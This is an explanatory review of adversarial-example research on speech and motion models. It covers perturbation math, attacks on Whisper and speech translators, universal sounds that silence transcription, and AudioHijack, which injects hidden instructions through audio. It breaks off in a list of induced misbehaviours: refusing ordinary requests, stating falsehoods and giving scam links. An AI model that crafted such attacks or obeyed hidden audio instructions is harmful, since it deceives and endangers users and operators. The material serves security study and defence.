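# Can Inaudible Sounds or Unnoticed Gestures Steer an AI System? The Evidence from Adversarial-Example Research

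## Inputs people do not notice and what it means to steer a model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned system err, although a person would notice little or no difference. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The perturbation is what the attacker adds to the original input. According to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, researchers demonstrated the effect on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general way to compute such inputs for neural networks. Much of the early work concerned images, and work on speech recognition and video followed. Language models now take in sound directly and operate other software, so a manipulated recording can cause an unwanted action as well as a wrong transcript.

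Inaudible sounds or unnoticed gestures can steer a single response from an AI system, but whether they succeed depends heavily on the conditions. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can often compute a faint change to a recording that makes the model produce a chosen output. The attack becomes less reliable when the sound has to cross a room, the model is unknown, or people nearby must not become suspicious. Attacks that still work under those conditions tend to use sounds that people can hear but do not recognise as commands. Ultrasound is a partial exception, because microphone hardware can turn it into a signal that the software treats as speech. The evidence on gestures and body motion is thinner and comes mostly from recorded data and simulation. Processing a sound does not change a model's weights, so a lasting effect requires another route, such as the training data or a memory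 that the system reads again later.

### How sound becomes model input

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second, producing a number called a sample each time. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech models, 30 seconds of sound is a list of 480,000 numbers. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, and the attacker adds each number in it to the corresponding number in the recording.

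Most systems then convert the samples into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, describes the usual steps. Software picks out the stretches that contain speech, removes high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. A Fourier transform measures the energy at each frequency in a frame. A mel filter regroups those energies on a scale modelled on human hearing, and a logarithm compresses them roughly as the ear compresses loudness. The medical speech model in *Au-M-ol* (2026) uses the input stage of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and sorts the energy into 80 bands, so thirty seconds of sound become a grid of 80 by 3,000 cells.

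Engineers wrote these conversion steps by hand, and the steps only approximate human hearing. Attackers can therefore target the conversion itself, and Abdullah and colleagues found that such attacks depend less on the particular model that receives its output.

Older voice assistants pass the spectrogram to a recogniser, which writes a transcript for a separate program to act on. An audio-language model skips the transcript. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which an encoder turns the waveform into a shorter sequence of representations and an adapter fits those to the language model. The representations may be continuous features (lists of real numbers) or discrete audio tokens (entries from a fixed codebook). The model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses continuous features, with one list for every 0.08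 seconds of sound. The model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses tokens. Its converter replaces each run of 600 samples, at 24,000 samples a second, with one of 4,096 codes, which makes 40 tokens a second. Google's *Audio understanding* page gives a figure of 32 tokens a second for the Gemini models.

Replacing sound with the nearest code rounds away small changes unless they push the representation across the boundary between two codes, which changes the token. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports a token error rate of 99.88% in one such converter, using perturbations designed with access to that same converter. Random noise of equal energy produced a rate of 56.12%. Changed tokens do not necessarily change the message, however. In a second model, HuBERT, the same kind of noise produced a word error rate of only 9.83%, compared with 192.84% for the designed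 perturbation (the rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors). The direction of a small change matters far more than its energy.

Inside the language model, audio tokens or features are in the same sequence as the user's typed words. A recording the user wants summarised therefore arrives through the same channel as the request to summarise it. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone hides an instruction in material the model was only meant to process and the model follows it.

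### How motion becomes model input

A model receives video as a series of still frames, often only a few. By default, Gemini samples one frame per second and uses 66 or 258 tokens for each, depending on the resolution setting. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. A half-second hand signal can fall between two samples and never reach the model. Some newer Gemini models can also select which parts of a video to load based on the user's question, so an attacker who does not know the question cannot be sure which frames the model will load.

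Other systems work from measurements of movement rather than pictures. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset and Benchmarks for Human Activity Scene Understanding*, recorded 30 people performing 40 everyday actions in seven forms at once. Four were camera images (colour, depth, infrared and thermal). The others were a three-dimensional skeleton of 17 joints, millimetre-wave radar, and sensors on the wrists, ankles and waist that measure acceleration and rotation. Each frame of the skeleton is only 51 numbers. The system in *OrganicHAR* (2026) tracks 25 body points six to eight times a second and calculates joint speeds and accelerations from them. It also derives velocities and changes of direction from Doppler radar. Worn sensors take readings more often. One dataset in the survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025) contains readings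 from a three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope, each taken 100 times a second, which gives 600 numbers a second.

An attacker can edit these numbers in a file, or a person can move differently in front of the sensor. These are very different kinds of evidence, because an edit can shift one joint in one frame in a way that no body could reproduce, whereas a real movement changes many readings together and is limited by anatomy. Recognition systems also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, recognition was right 92.57% of the time from thermal images and 90.89% from colour video, but only 46.63% from radar and 45.52% from worn sensors. A wrong answer from a system that already errs more than half the time proves little unless the same system gets the unaltered movement right.

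### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers use the word "imperceptible" for three different situations. In the first, the signal lies outside the range of human senses. Human hearing runs from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, so nobody can hear ultrasound at 25 kHz, however strong it is. Infrared light is likewise outside the range the eye can see.

In the second, the signal is within range but is too weak to notice or is hidden by a stronger sound, an effect called masking. A loud vowel, for example, hides a faint tone close to it in pitch and time. Zhang and colleagues calculated a masking threshold for every moment and frequency band of a recording and penalised only the perturbation energy above it. This matches human hearing better than simply capping how much each audio sample may change, as many studies do. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out that a perturbation can stay within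 such a cap and still be plainly audible, or exceed it and be inaudible beneath the speech.

In the third situation, people notice the signal but don't understand it. They hear a hiss, a burst of gabbled speech or a sentence in a language they don't speak, and see no reason to suspect a command. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses disguises of this sort, as well as inaudible ones, to attack voice agents. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) shows that people can notice speech without fully understanding it. In that study, 16 participants rated videos with added speech. At a low volume, the added voice went unnoticed in 77.3% of ratings. At a higher volume, 69.6% of ratings reported a voice, but only 4.3% reported understanding every word. An abstract could use the word "stealthy" for either result.

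The usual yardstick for the second meaning is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original sound with the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (signal power ÷ perturbation power)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a fainter perturbation. At 30 dB, the perturbation has one thousandth of the signal's power. Power grows with the square of amplitude, the size of the swing in the waveform, so the perturbation has about one thirty-second of the signal's amplitude. At 20 dB, the fractions are one hundredth and one tenth.

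A perturbation can be audible even when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is high. *TransferBreaker* (2026) used perturbations at an SNR of 27 dB, which means they had about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech. Its analysis of roughly four hours of audio describes a steady background hiss that listeners may faintly hear in the pauses between words. SNR is an average over the recording, and the pauses contain no speech to mask the hiss. SNR is also not useful for judging whether people can hear ultrasound, which can be powerful and still inaudible.

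### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack only has to cause some error, such as a garbled transcript. A targeted attack must produce an output that the attacker chose beforehand. Steering in the full sense requires the second kind, and a high success rate for the first is weak evidence of it. In the standard formulation, which Abdullah and colleagues reproduce, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

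l(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

Here x is the original recording, f is the model and y is the output the attacker wants. The function l measures how far the model's output is from y, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and c sets the penalty for making it larger. For an untargeted attack, y becomes the correct output and the sign of l flips, so the search moves the model's output away from the correct one.

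How well an attacker can carry out this search depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each sample affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most submit inputs and observe the replies. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, where the attacker might know a model's design but not its weights. Many developers publish their weights, which gives anyone white-box access to those models. An attacker without access to a model can design the input on a published one and then try it on the hidden one. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer.

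### What "reliably" has to mean

A success rate is the share of trials in which the input had the intended effect. It means little without the model, the setting and the number of trials. For example, a 90 per cent success rate is harder to achieve by playing sounds across a living room than by feeding audio files directly into a known model. The conditions below run roughly from easy to hard.

1. One file, one known model. The attacker has the weights, prepares a particular recording and feeds it in digitally, with no loudspeaker or microphone involved.
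2. Unknown user requests. The attacker controls the recording but not what the user asks about it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, study this case: the same sound has to work whether the user wants a transcript, a summary or the name of a song.
3. Playback in a room. Loudspeaker, echoes, distance and microphone all distort the perturbation. Researchers often simulate this by applying a room's measured echo pattern to the whole sound, as *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) explains, but a simulated room is still a calculation on a file. Perturbations strong enough to survive real playback are typically audible, according to *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026).
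4. An unknown model. The attacker has to rely on transfer or on repeated queries, and the provider may replace the model at any time.
5. An unsuspecting person present. Somebody is in the room, perhaps talking over the attack, and must neither become suspicious nor step in.
6. Active defences. The system filters its input, checks who is speaking or asks for confirmation. The attacker may know this and adapt, and NIST notes a history of published defences that failed once stronger attackers tried them.

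Studies seldom take on these conditions in order of difficulty. Chen and colleagues handle requests they don't know in advance and require the altered sound to stay close to the original, but they assume access to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues do without the weights and play sounds near a user who is speaking, but several of their sounds are clearly audible. Combining the best figures from each study would describe an attack that nobody has demonstrated, and neither result implies that such an attack is possible.

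### How far an effect reaches

An effect on one response changes only the answer or action that the system produces from the manipulated input. An effect on one session continues into later turns of the conversation, because the input, or the model's reply to it, remains in the text and media that the model processes each time it answers. A durable change in behaviour remains after the manipulated input is gone, including in new conversations.

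Earlier inputs and outputs can influence later turns in the same session. Google states that Gemini keeps a video's content available across the turns of a conversation, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which sounds planted instructions in a model's output and so influenced the dialogue that followed. These effects do not change the model durably, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. NIST separates attacks on a deployed model from attacks during training. Training attacks include backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger, possibly a sound or a gesture, is present. Planting a backdoor requires some control over how the model is made, such as its training data or code, and playing sounds to a finished product does not provide that control.

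An attack can do lasting harm even if it affects only one response. That response can send an email or move money, and the system's return to normal behavior a moment later doesn't undo the loss.

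## Theory of why a small change in the input can move the output

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a model that only multiplies and adds is vulnerable to tiny perturbations if its input contains enough numbers. Researchers had at first suspected that neural networks were vulnerable because they are extremely nonlinear, so that a small change in the input could produce almost any output.

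### Many small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products to get a score. Suppose the score decides whether a device reports its wake word. An attacker who knows the weights raises a sample slightly where its weight is positive and lowers it slightly where its weight is negative, so every change pushes the score the same way. If each sample changes by ε, the weights have an average size of m and there are n samples, then

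shift in score = ε × m × n

One second of sound sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples, here with values between −1 and 1. If each weight has a magnitude of 0.01, changing every sample by 0.001, with the same sign as its weight, raises the score by 0.001 × 0.01 × 16,000 = 0.16. If the speech has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05, the signal-to-noise ratio of this perturbation is 34 dB.

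If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects on the score cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of samples. It is 0.001 × 0.01 × √16,000, or about 0.0013, which is about 126 times smaller than the 0.16 shift from the designed perturbation. Random noise would have to be 42 dB stronger to move the score as far. Ordinary noise has no particular relation to the weights, so it is mostly harmless at levels where designed noise is not. Whether a shift of 0.16 changes the decision depends on how close the score already was to the threshold.

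Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a real network that reads handwritten digits. The network misread 89.4% of designed examples. A network trained with random noise still misread 86.2%, while one trained on designed examples misread only 17.9%.

Because the shift grows with n, an attacker gains less from this effect with motion data than with audio. The worn sensors described earlier produce 600 numbers a second. If the weights were the same size, an attacker would have to change each reading about 27 times as much as each audio sample to get the same shift. That shift would be only about 24 times what random noise of the same size would typically produce. Real weights vary, so these figures illustrate the principle but do not predict how a particular system would behave.

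Engineers design many components of neural networks to behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether to raise or lower each input number, then changes them all by ε in a single step. It reliably caused errors in a wide variety of image models. When Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried the method on a speech recogniser called DeepSpeech, it could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen phrase. Progress towards the phrase was fast at first and then stalled, which they attributed to nonlinearity in the spectrogram stage and in the network itself. In speech, then, the linear argument explains how a single step can cause errors better than it explains how an attacker could steer the output.

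### Searching for a chosen output

To steer the model, an attacker changes the input in small steps, using gradients to recalculate the direction each time. For each audio sample, the gradient gives the slope of the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the target. From the slope, the attacker can tell whether raising that sample a little would bring the output closer to the target, and how quickly. Software can compute all 16,000 slopes for a second of sound in one backward pass through the network and the spectrogram stage. Developers use the same arithmetic to adjust a model's weights during training, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

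The objective is the one set out earlier, a loss plus a penalty on the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner squared the size and added a ceiling on loudness:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ no greater than τ

where t is the target phrase and ℓ the loss. The constant c now multiplies the loss, so a larger value favours the target over faintness. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the ceiling τ and searched again, until they could find no solution.

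The speech recogniser DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames and gives a probability for every character in every frame. A phrase's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to spread its characters across the frames, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

An attacker who wants a specific long sentence has a far narrower target than one who wants any error, because the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with length and only one matches that sentence exactly. If each of 30 characters independently had a 95% chance of coming out right, the whole phrase would come out right only 21% of the time. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character required roughly 0.1 dB more perturbation, so 30 more characters need about twice the power. Making the recogniser transcribe nothing was easier than forcing a phrase, and took a perturbation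 more than 45 dB below the original. Longer recordings were also easier to redirect, partly because the attacker can suppress unwanted sounds and keep those that happen to fit.

The choice of loss function also affects how large the perturbation must be. The standard loss keeps raising the probability of letters that are already correct, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner produced quieter perturbations with a loss that ignores a letter once it is the most probable one, but the system then reliably transcribed the exact phrase only when it used the simplest method of turning probabilities into text.

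Some systems contain a step with no useful slope. A token-based audio-language model, for example, rounds sound to the nearest code, and a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the code the same, so the slope is zero. Chen and colleagues replace this hard choice of a code with a sampling step that does have a slope. They also choose a different kind of target, a behaviour such as refusing a request or calling a tool. To produce it, they make the model write a chosen instruction into its own response, and the model then acts on that instruction as if the user had given it.

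### Why one perturbation can fool several models

An attacker without the weights depends on transfer, and the search above gives no reason why a perturbation designed on one model should work on another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the reason in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

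E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot perceive. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, and when they do, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both models.

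To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images until a trained model assigned each one to a different class, then labelled the images with those new classes. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. They then gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. In a further comparison of five network designs, adversarial examples transferred more often to the designs that learned more from such a training set.

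The theory has several critics. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and cannot teach a new model anything useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features may not be the only cause. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information could have leaked into the relabelled images. That may have raised the 63.3% slightly, but it cannot explain the 43.7%, because in that case the visible information worked against the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects more broadly that Ilyas and colleagues judged usefulness only in supervised image classification, whereas a truly useful feature should also help under other ways of learning. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the features are predictive, but describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which label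 a computer would give to most of the adversarial images shown, so some of these patterns may be less foreign to human perception than the theory suggests.

A rival explanation, from Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, is that attacks exploit overlap between the features a network stores. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features a little so that the interference adds up, much as the small changes do in the linear argument. In toy models that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether training against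 attacks reduced overlap, and they could measure overlap only indirectly. They note that researchers have reached no consensus on the mechanism.

All of this evidence comes from toy models and images. If fragile features also explain adversarial sounds, how well an attack transfers from one model to another should depend on how similar their learned features are, which an attacker cannot check without access to both models.

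### Preparing for conditions the attacker cannot control

The faintest perturbation that works in one exact situation only just works, so almost any disturbance can undo it. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to upset normal recognition was enough to remove their chosen phrase. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker lists the disturbances that might occur, such as rotation, lighting or noise, and looks for an altered input x′ that works on average across them:

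maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random disturbance, y is the chosen output, d measures the difference a person might perceive, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. At each step, the attacker draws new disturbances, calculates the gradient through each one, and follows their average.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to print a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle. The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. It labeled a baseball as an espresso, as the baseball's design intended, in 59 of 100.

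Each added condition tends to require a larger perturbation. A new requirement can only remove candidates from the set of perturbations that work, so the smallest remaining one can never be fainter than before. In the linear model, suppose each condition gives the model a different set of effective weights, all equally strong and entirely unrelated to one another. A perturbation that shifts the score by the same amount under all k conditions must then be √k times larger than one for a single condition, which is 10 dB more for ten conditions. The increase is smaller if the conditions are related. If they require opposing changes to the input, the increase is larger, or no perturbation works at all.

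In speech, Carlini and Wagner found that a perturbation had to be about 10 dB stronger to survive faint random noise and about 15 dB stronger, or some thirty times the power, to survive MP3 compression. Chen and colleagues treat the user's unknown request as another condition the perturbation must survive, and train it against many possible requests. They found that the request competes with the altered sound for the model's attention (the mechanism that decides how much each part of the input counts), so they added a term to the training objective that increases attention to the sound.

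### Guarantees that no small change will work

An attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists. Randomized smoothing yields the opposite kind of result, a proof that none exists below a certain size. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the most common answer cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

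R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise has standard deviation σ. The probability of the most common answer is p_A, and the probability of the runner-up is p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof uses the model that a perturbation could harm most among all those that would give the same vote. This is a linear model whose decision boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. With two possible answers, the perturbation lowers that model's probability for the winner to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since the actual model could be this one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

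If we add noise with σ = 0.01 to the one-second speech clip from the linear example, and 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer while 1% get another, the guarantee covers changes up to R = 0.01 × 2.33, or about 0.023. The designed perturbation changed 16,000 samples by 0.001 each, so its size is 0.001 × √16,000, or about 0.126, which is more than five times R. With σ = 0.05 and 99.4% agreement, R would also be about 0.126, but the noise would be as strong as the speech.

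Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained several smoothed models, each with a different amount of noise. The best model for a radius of 0.5 was correct and provably stable at that radius on 49% of images. The best model for a radius of 3 used four times as much noise, and was correct and provably stable at that radius on 12%. Its ordinary accuracy was 44%, compared with 67% for the first model. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and they allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.

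For short spoken commands, robustness can be guaranteed, but only against very small perturbations. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) certified a model that sorts one-second clips into 12 classes. The model classified about 92% of clips correctly with some guaranteed radius. The median radius ranged from 0.008 to 0.064 depending on the noise, which corresponds to perturbations between 84 and 66 dB below the speech. The perturbations in *TransferBreaker*, at 27 dB below the speech, have nearly 90 times the amplitude of the largest of these. The procedure accounts for part of the limit. The median radius is always 3.2 times σ, the most that Cohen and colleagues' formula can establish from 10,000 noisy copies, so the true safe distance may be greater.

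Park and colleagues also show that a certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing where the defender added the noise. Adding noise to the waveform gives a guarantee about changes to the waveform, while adding it to the spectrogram gives a guarantee about changes to spectrogram values, which does not translate directly into a limit on changes to the sound. On environmental sounds, the spectrogram version certified 68.42% of clips and the waveform version 65.53%, but these figures are not directly comparable because the guarantees cover different kinds of change.

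Full transcription is harder still, because there is usually no majority transcript to choose. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, report that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produce 100 different transcripts. They proved a weaker guarantee about the word error rate. If the transcript of a noisy copy stays within a chosen error rate with probability p above one half, then after any perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), transcripts will still stay within that rate more often than not. A transcript within the rate can still contain one wrong word that reverses an instruction. The calculation also needs thousands of runs per recording, which they describe as an open problem for large recognisers.

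Certification covers detectors of synthetic voices even less. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) reports that these detectors have received little research attention and that existing certification techniques generally cannot handle synthetic speech. A guarantee for small changes to an existing recording does not cover a cloned voice, because the clone is a new recording. Speech is therefore a good example of the gap described in the title of *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025).

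### Hearing and rooms

Neither the attacks nor the guarantees fully model a human listener. The perturbation in the linear example changes every sample by 0.001 for a whole second. An attacker could put the same energy into a hundredth of a second by changing 160 samples by 0.01 each. Both versions have a size of 0.126 and an SNR of 34 dB, but the second is a short burst that a listener may well hear if it falls in a pause. A large change can also leave the words people hear the same. Playing a recording at half volume, for example, changes it by half its own amplitude, far beyond any certified radius. Attackers can put a better measure of hearing into the penalty, but only listening tests can show whether people notice the result.

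A room causes a similar difficulty, because echoes and loudspeakers reshape the whole sound rather than just adding a small disturbance. Expectation over transformation prepares a perturbation only for the conditions the attacker included. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the true range of physical conditions and had to optimise for an approximation, which was good enough for a turtle in front of a camera. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 recordings, which they had not designed for playback, stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

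## Experiments on sound files with full access to the model

When Carlini and Wagner fed the same recordings to DeepSpeech as files, all 1,000 produced the chosen phrase. They had made the recordings from the first 100 test clips in Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences, choosing ten wrong transcripts at random for each clip. A trial counted as a success only if the output matched the target exactly. Before this work, the best targeted attack on a speech recogniser could only replace a phrase with one that sounded similar.

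On average, the perturbation's highest peak was 31 dB below the clip's, or about one thirty-fifth of its height. For the middle 95% of perturbations, the gap ranged from 45 dB down to 15 dB, where the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the height of the clip's. These figures can't be converted directly into the signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) reported in later work, because SNR compares average power rather than peaks. Carlini and Wagner describe the changes as nearly inaudible and invite readers to listen to samples, but they did not run a listening test.

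The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music, which contained no words, as sentences. The peaks of the perturbation were about 20 dB below those of the music. At 18 dB below, a clip could produce 50 characters of text a second, the most that DeepSpeech can output. A single altered clip took about an hour to compute on one graphics card, or a few minutes per clip when ten were computed at once, so an attacker could prepare a file in advance but could not react to live speech.

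### Attacks on Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of speech, and it stays fairly accurate in ordinary noise and on unfamiliar recordings. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether it also stays accurate when the noise is designed to cause errors. The largest Whisper model normally got 1.6% of words wrong. Its error rate was 32.6% with white noise as powerful as the speech, and 34.1% with designed noise that had one ten-thousandth of the speech's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB). Designed noise of the same strength raised the smallest multilingual model's error rate from 5.8% to 96.1%.

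Whisper's varied training data evidently protected it only against random noise. Under attack at an SNR of 40 dB, a comparison model trained on far less speech had a word error rate of 63.2%, almost the same as the 61.5% for the Whisper model closest to it in size.

Those results came from 75 sentences and an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, Olivier and Raj tried to make Whisper write one fixed command telling a Google device to open a malicious website. Carlini and Wagner's method worked poorly at first because the first word of the output was hard to change, so Olivier and Raj gave that word extra weight in the search. They then succeeded on 14 of 17 sentences with the largest model, and on between 9 and 17 with the others. With so few sentences, one more success raises the rate by about six percentage points, so the differences between model sizes mean little. The loudness figures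 also call for caution, because the stated rule was to count only perturbations with an SNR above 30 dB, yet the successes on the largest model averaged 26.6 dB.

A cruder attack did more harm with a fainter sound. Whisper's multilingual versions identify the language of a recording before transcribing it, and a perturbation at an SNR of 45 dB made them identify the wrong one. The word error rate then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data. The output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the wrong one, so an attacker can use this method to ruin a transcript but not to choose its content.

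All but one of these perturbations required the complete sentence in advance, and the exception, a reusable version of the language attack, did less damage. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an untargeted attack, which aims only to spoil the transcript, that works without the complete sentence. A program records the first few seconds, a language model predicts the words likely to follow, and a separate network generates a perturbation for the next three seconds. This takes about 0.6 seconds, fast enough to keep pace with live speech in simulations on sound files. At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, another widely used recogniser, from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the damage of the best earlier attack that worked under the same time limit.

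### One sound for any recording

An attacker can also avoid the delay by preparing a single sound that works on nearly every recording. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a 0.64-second sound to add before any speech that someone wants to keep from being transcribed. Whisper ends each transcript with an end marker, and the sound makes that marker the most likely first output, so the transcript is empty. The attack used a different sound for each of eight versions of Whisper and produced empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of 2,939 recordings that weren't used to design the sounds. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

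The sounds also worked on more than 92% of recordings from three other collections, including lectures and television broadcasts. Someone could use them to get hateful speech past automatic moderation, or to keep private speech out of automated transcripts. They were much less reliable when Whisper had a different task, and the success rate fell to 10.5% when the medium-sized multilingual model was translating French into English. A sound made for one version of Whisper is unlikely to work on another unless the attacker includes both in the search. Raina and colleagues expect the sound to resemble static, based on its spectrum, and people may well hear it without suspecting its purpose.

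Carlini and Wagner had already found that an empty transcript is the easiest target. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) tried the harder task of making Whisper translate speech when its operator had set it to transcribe. With French recordings, a quiet 0.64-second sound turned the output into English about 43% of the time, and a louder one did so about 62% of the time. A sound lasting just over five seconds, with an amplitude limit a hundred times that of the quiet one, raised the rate to 98%. Whisper either translated a whole recording or transcribed it as usual, and a stronger sound increased the share of recordings it translated.

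The attack switched Whisper's output to English more reliably than it produced good translations. For French, the forced translations were about as good as the ones Whisper produces when an operator requests them. For German and Russian they were clearly worse, even though more than 95% of the output was English. The word error rate for Russian, measured against a reference translation, was 96.8%, compared with 61.6% for Whisper's normal translations.

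The approach also works on models that combine a speech encoder with a large language model. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, found that a 0.64-second sound silenced Qwen2-Audio on none of the test recordings, while a 3.2-second sound silenced it on nearly all of them. On Granite-Speech, an ordinary choice about how to run the model cut the longer sound's success rate from 98.5%, when the model took the most likely word at each step, to 46%, when it compared five candidate transcripts before choosing one. The researchers also designed sounds that silence a model only for speakers of a particular gender or language, which would be harder to discover because the system would keep working for everyone else.

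Speech translation systems are also vulnerable. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that these systems sometimes translate pure music into definite sentences. They exploited this by steering a music generator until a translation model turned its tune into an insult or another chosen phrase. An attacker could add the same tune to many videos without designing a new perturbation for each. Listeners have no original recording to compare it with, so the attack stays hidden as long as they take the tune for ordinary background music.

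### Steering a model without knowing the request

In the experiments on recognisers and translators, the operator has fixed the task and the attacker can plan around it, but an audio-language model can receive almost any request along with the recording. Chen and colleagues designed AudioHijack for a third-party attacker who controls the recording but cannot see or influence the request. The attacker might upload a song or podcast, speak in an online meeting that an AI system is summarising, or post a clip that somebody's software agent later downloads. In most earlier attacks on these models, the attacker was the user and controlled the entire input, usually to get round the model's safety training. Chen and colleagues found only one previous study of the third-party case, which covered two models and used clearly perceptible changes.

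AudioHijack makes the instruction appear in the model's own reply, for example as an agreement to search the web for something. The more obvious approach is to mix a spoken command into the recording, but people could hear it, and it would only work on models that follow spoken instructions.

To keep its changes hard to hear, the method also divides the recording into pieces a fifth of a second long and passes each through a short filter that imitates the echo of a room. The attacker adjusts the filters until the model produces the target text. The changes follow the natural rise and fall of the recording and sound like slight reverberation instead of hiss. The filters did better than added noise on acoustic measurements, but there was no listening test.

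### Results on thirteen models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. Nine take in sound as continuous features, three as tokens, and one as both. They chose ten target replies covering five kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the recording is empty or that the model cannot process audio
- refusing an ordinary request
- passing on a false fact, such as that scientists have proved the Earth is flat
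- giving the user a link to a scam site
- adopting a persona, such as a pirate

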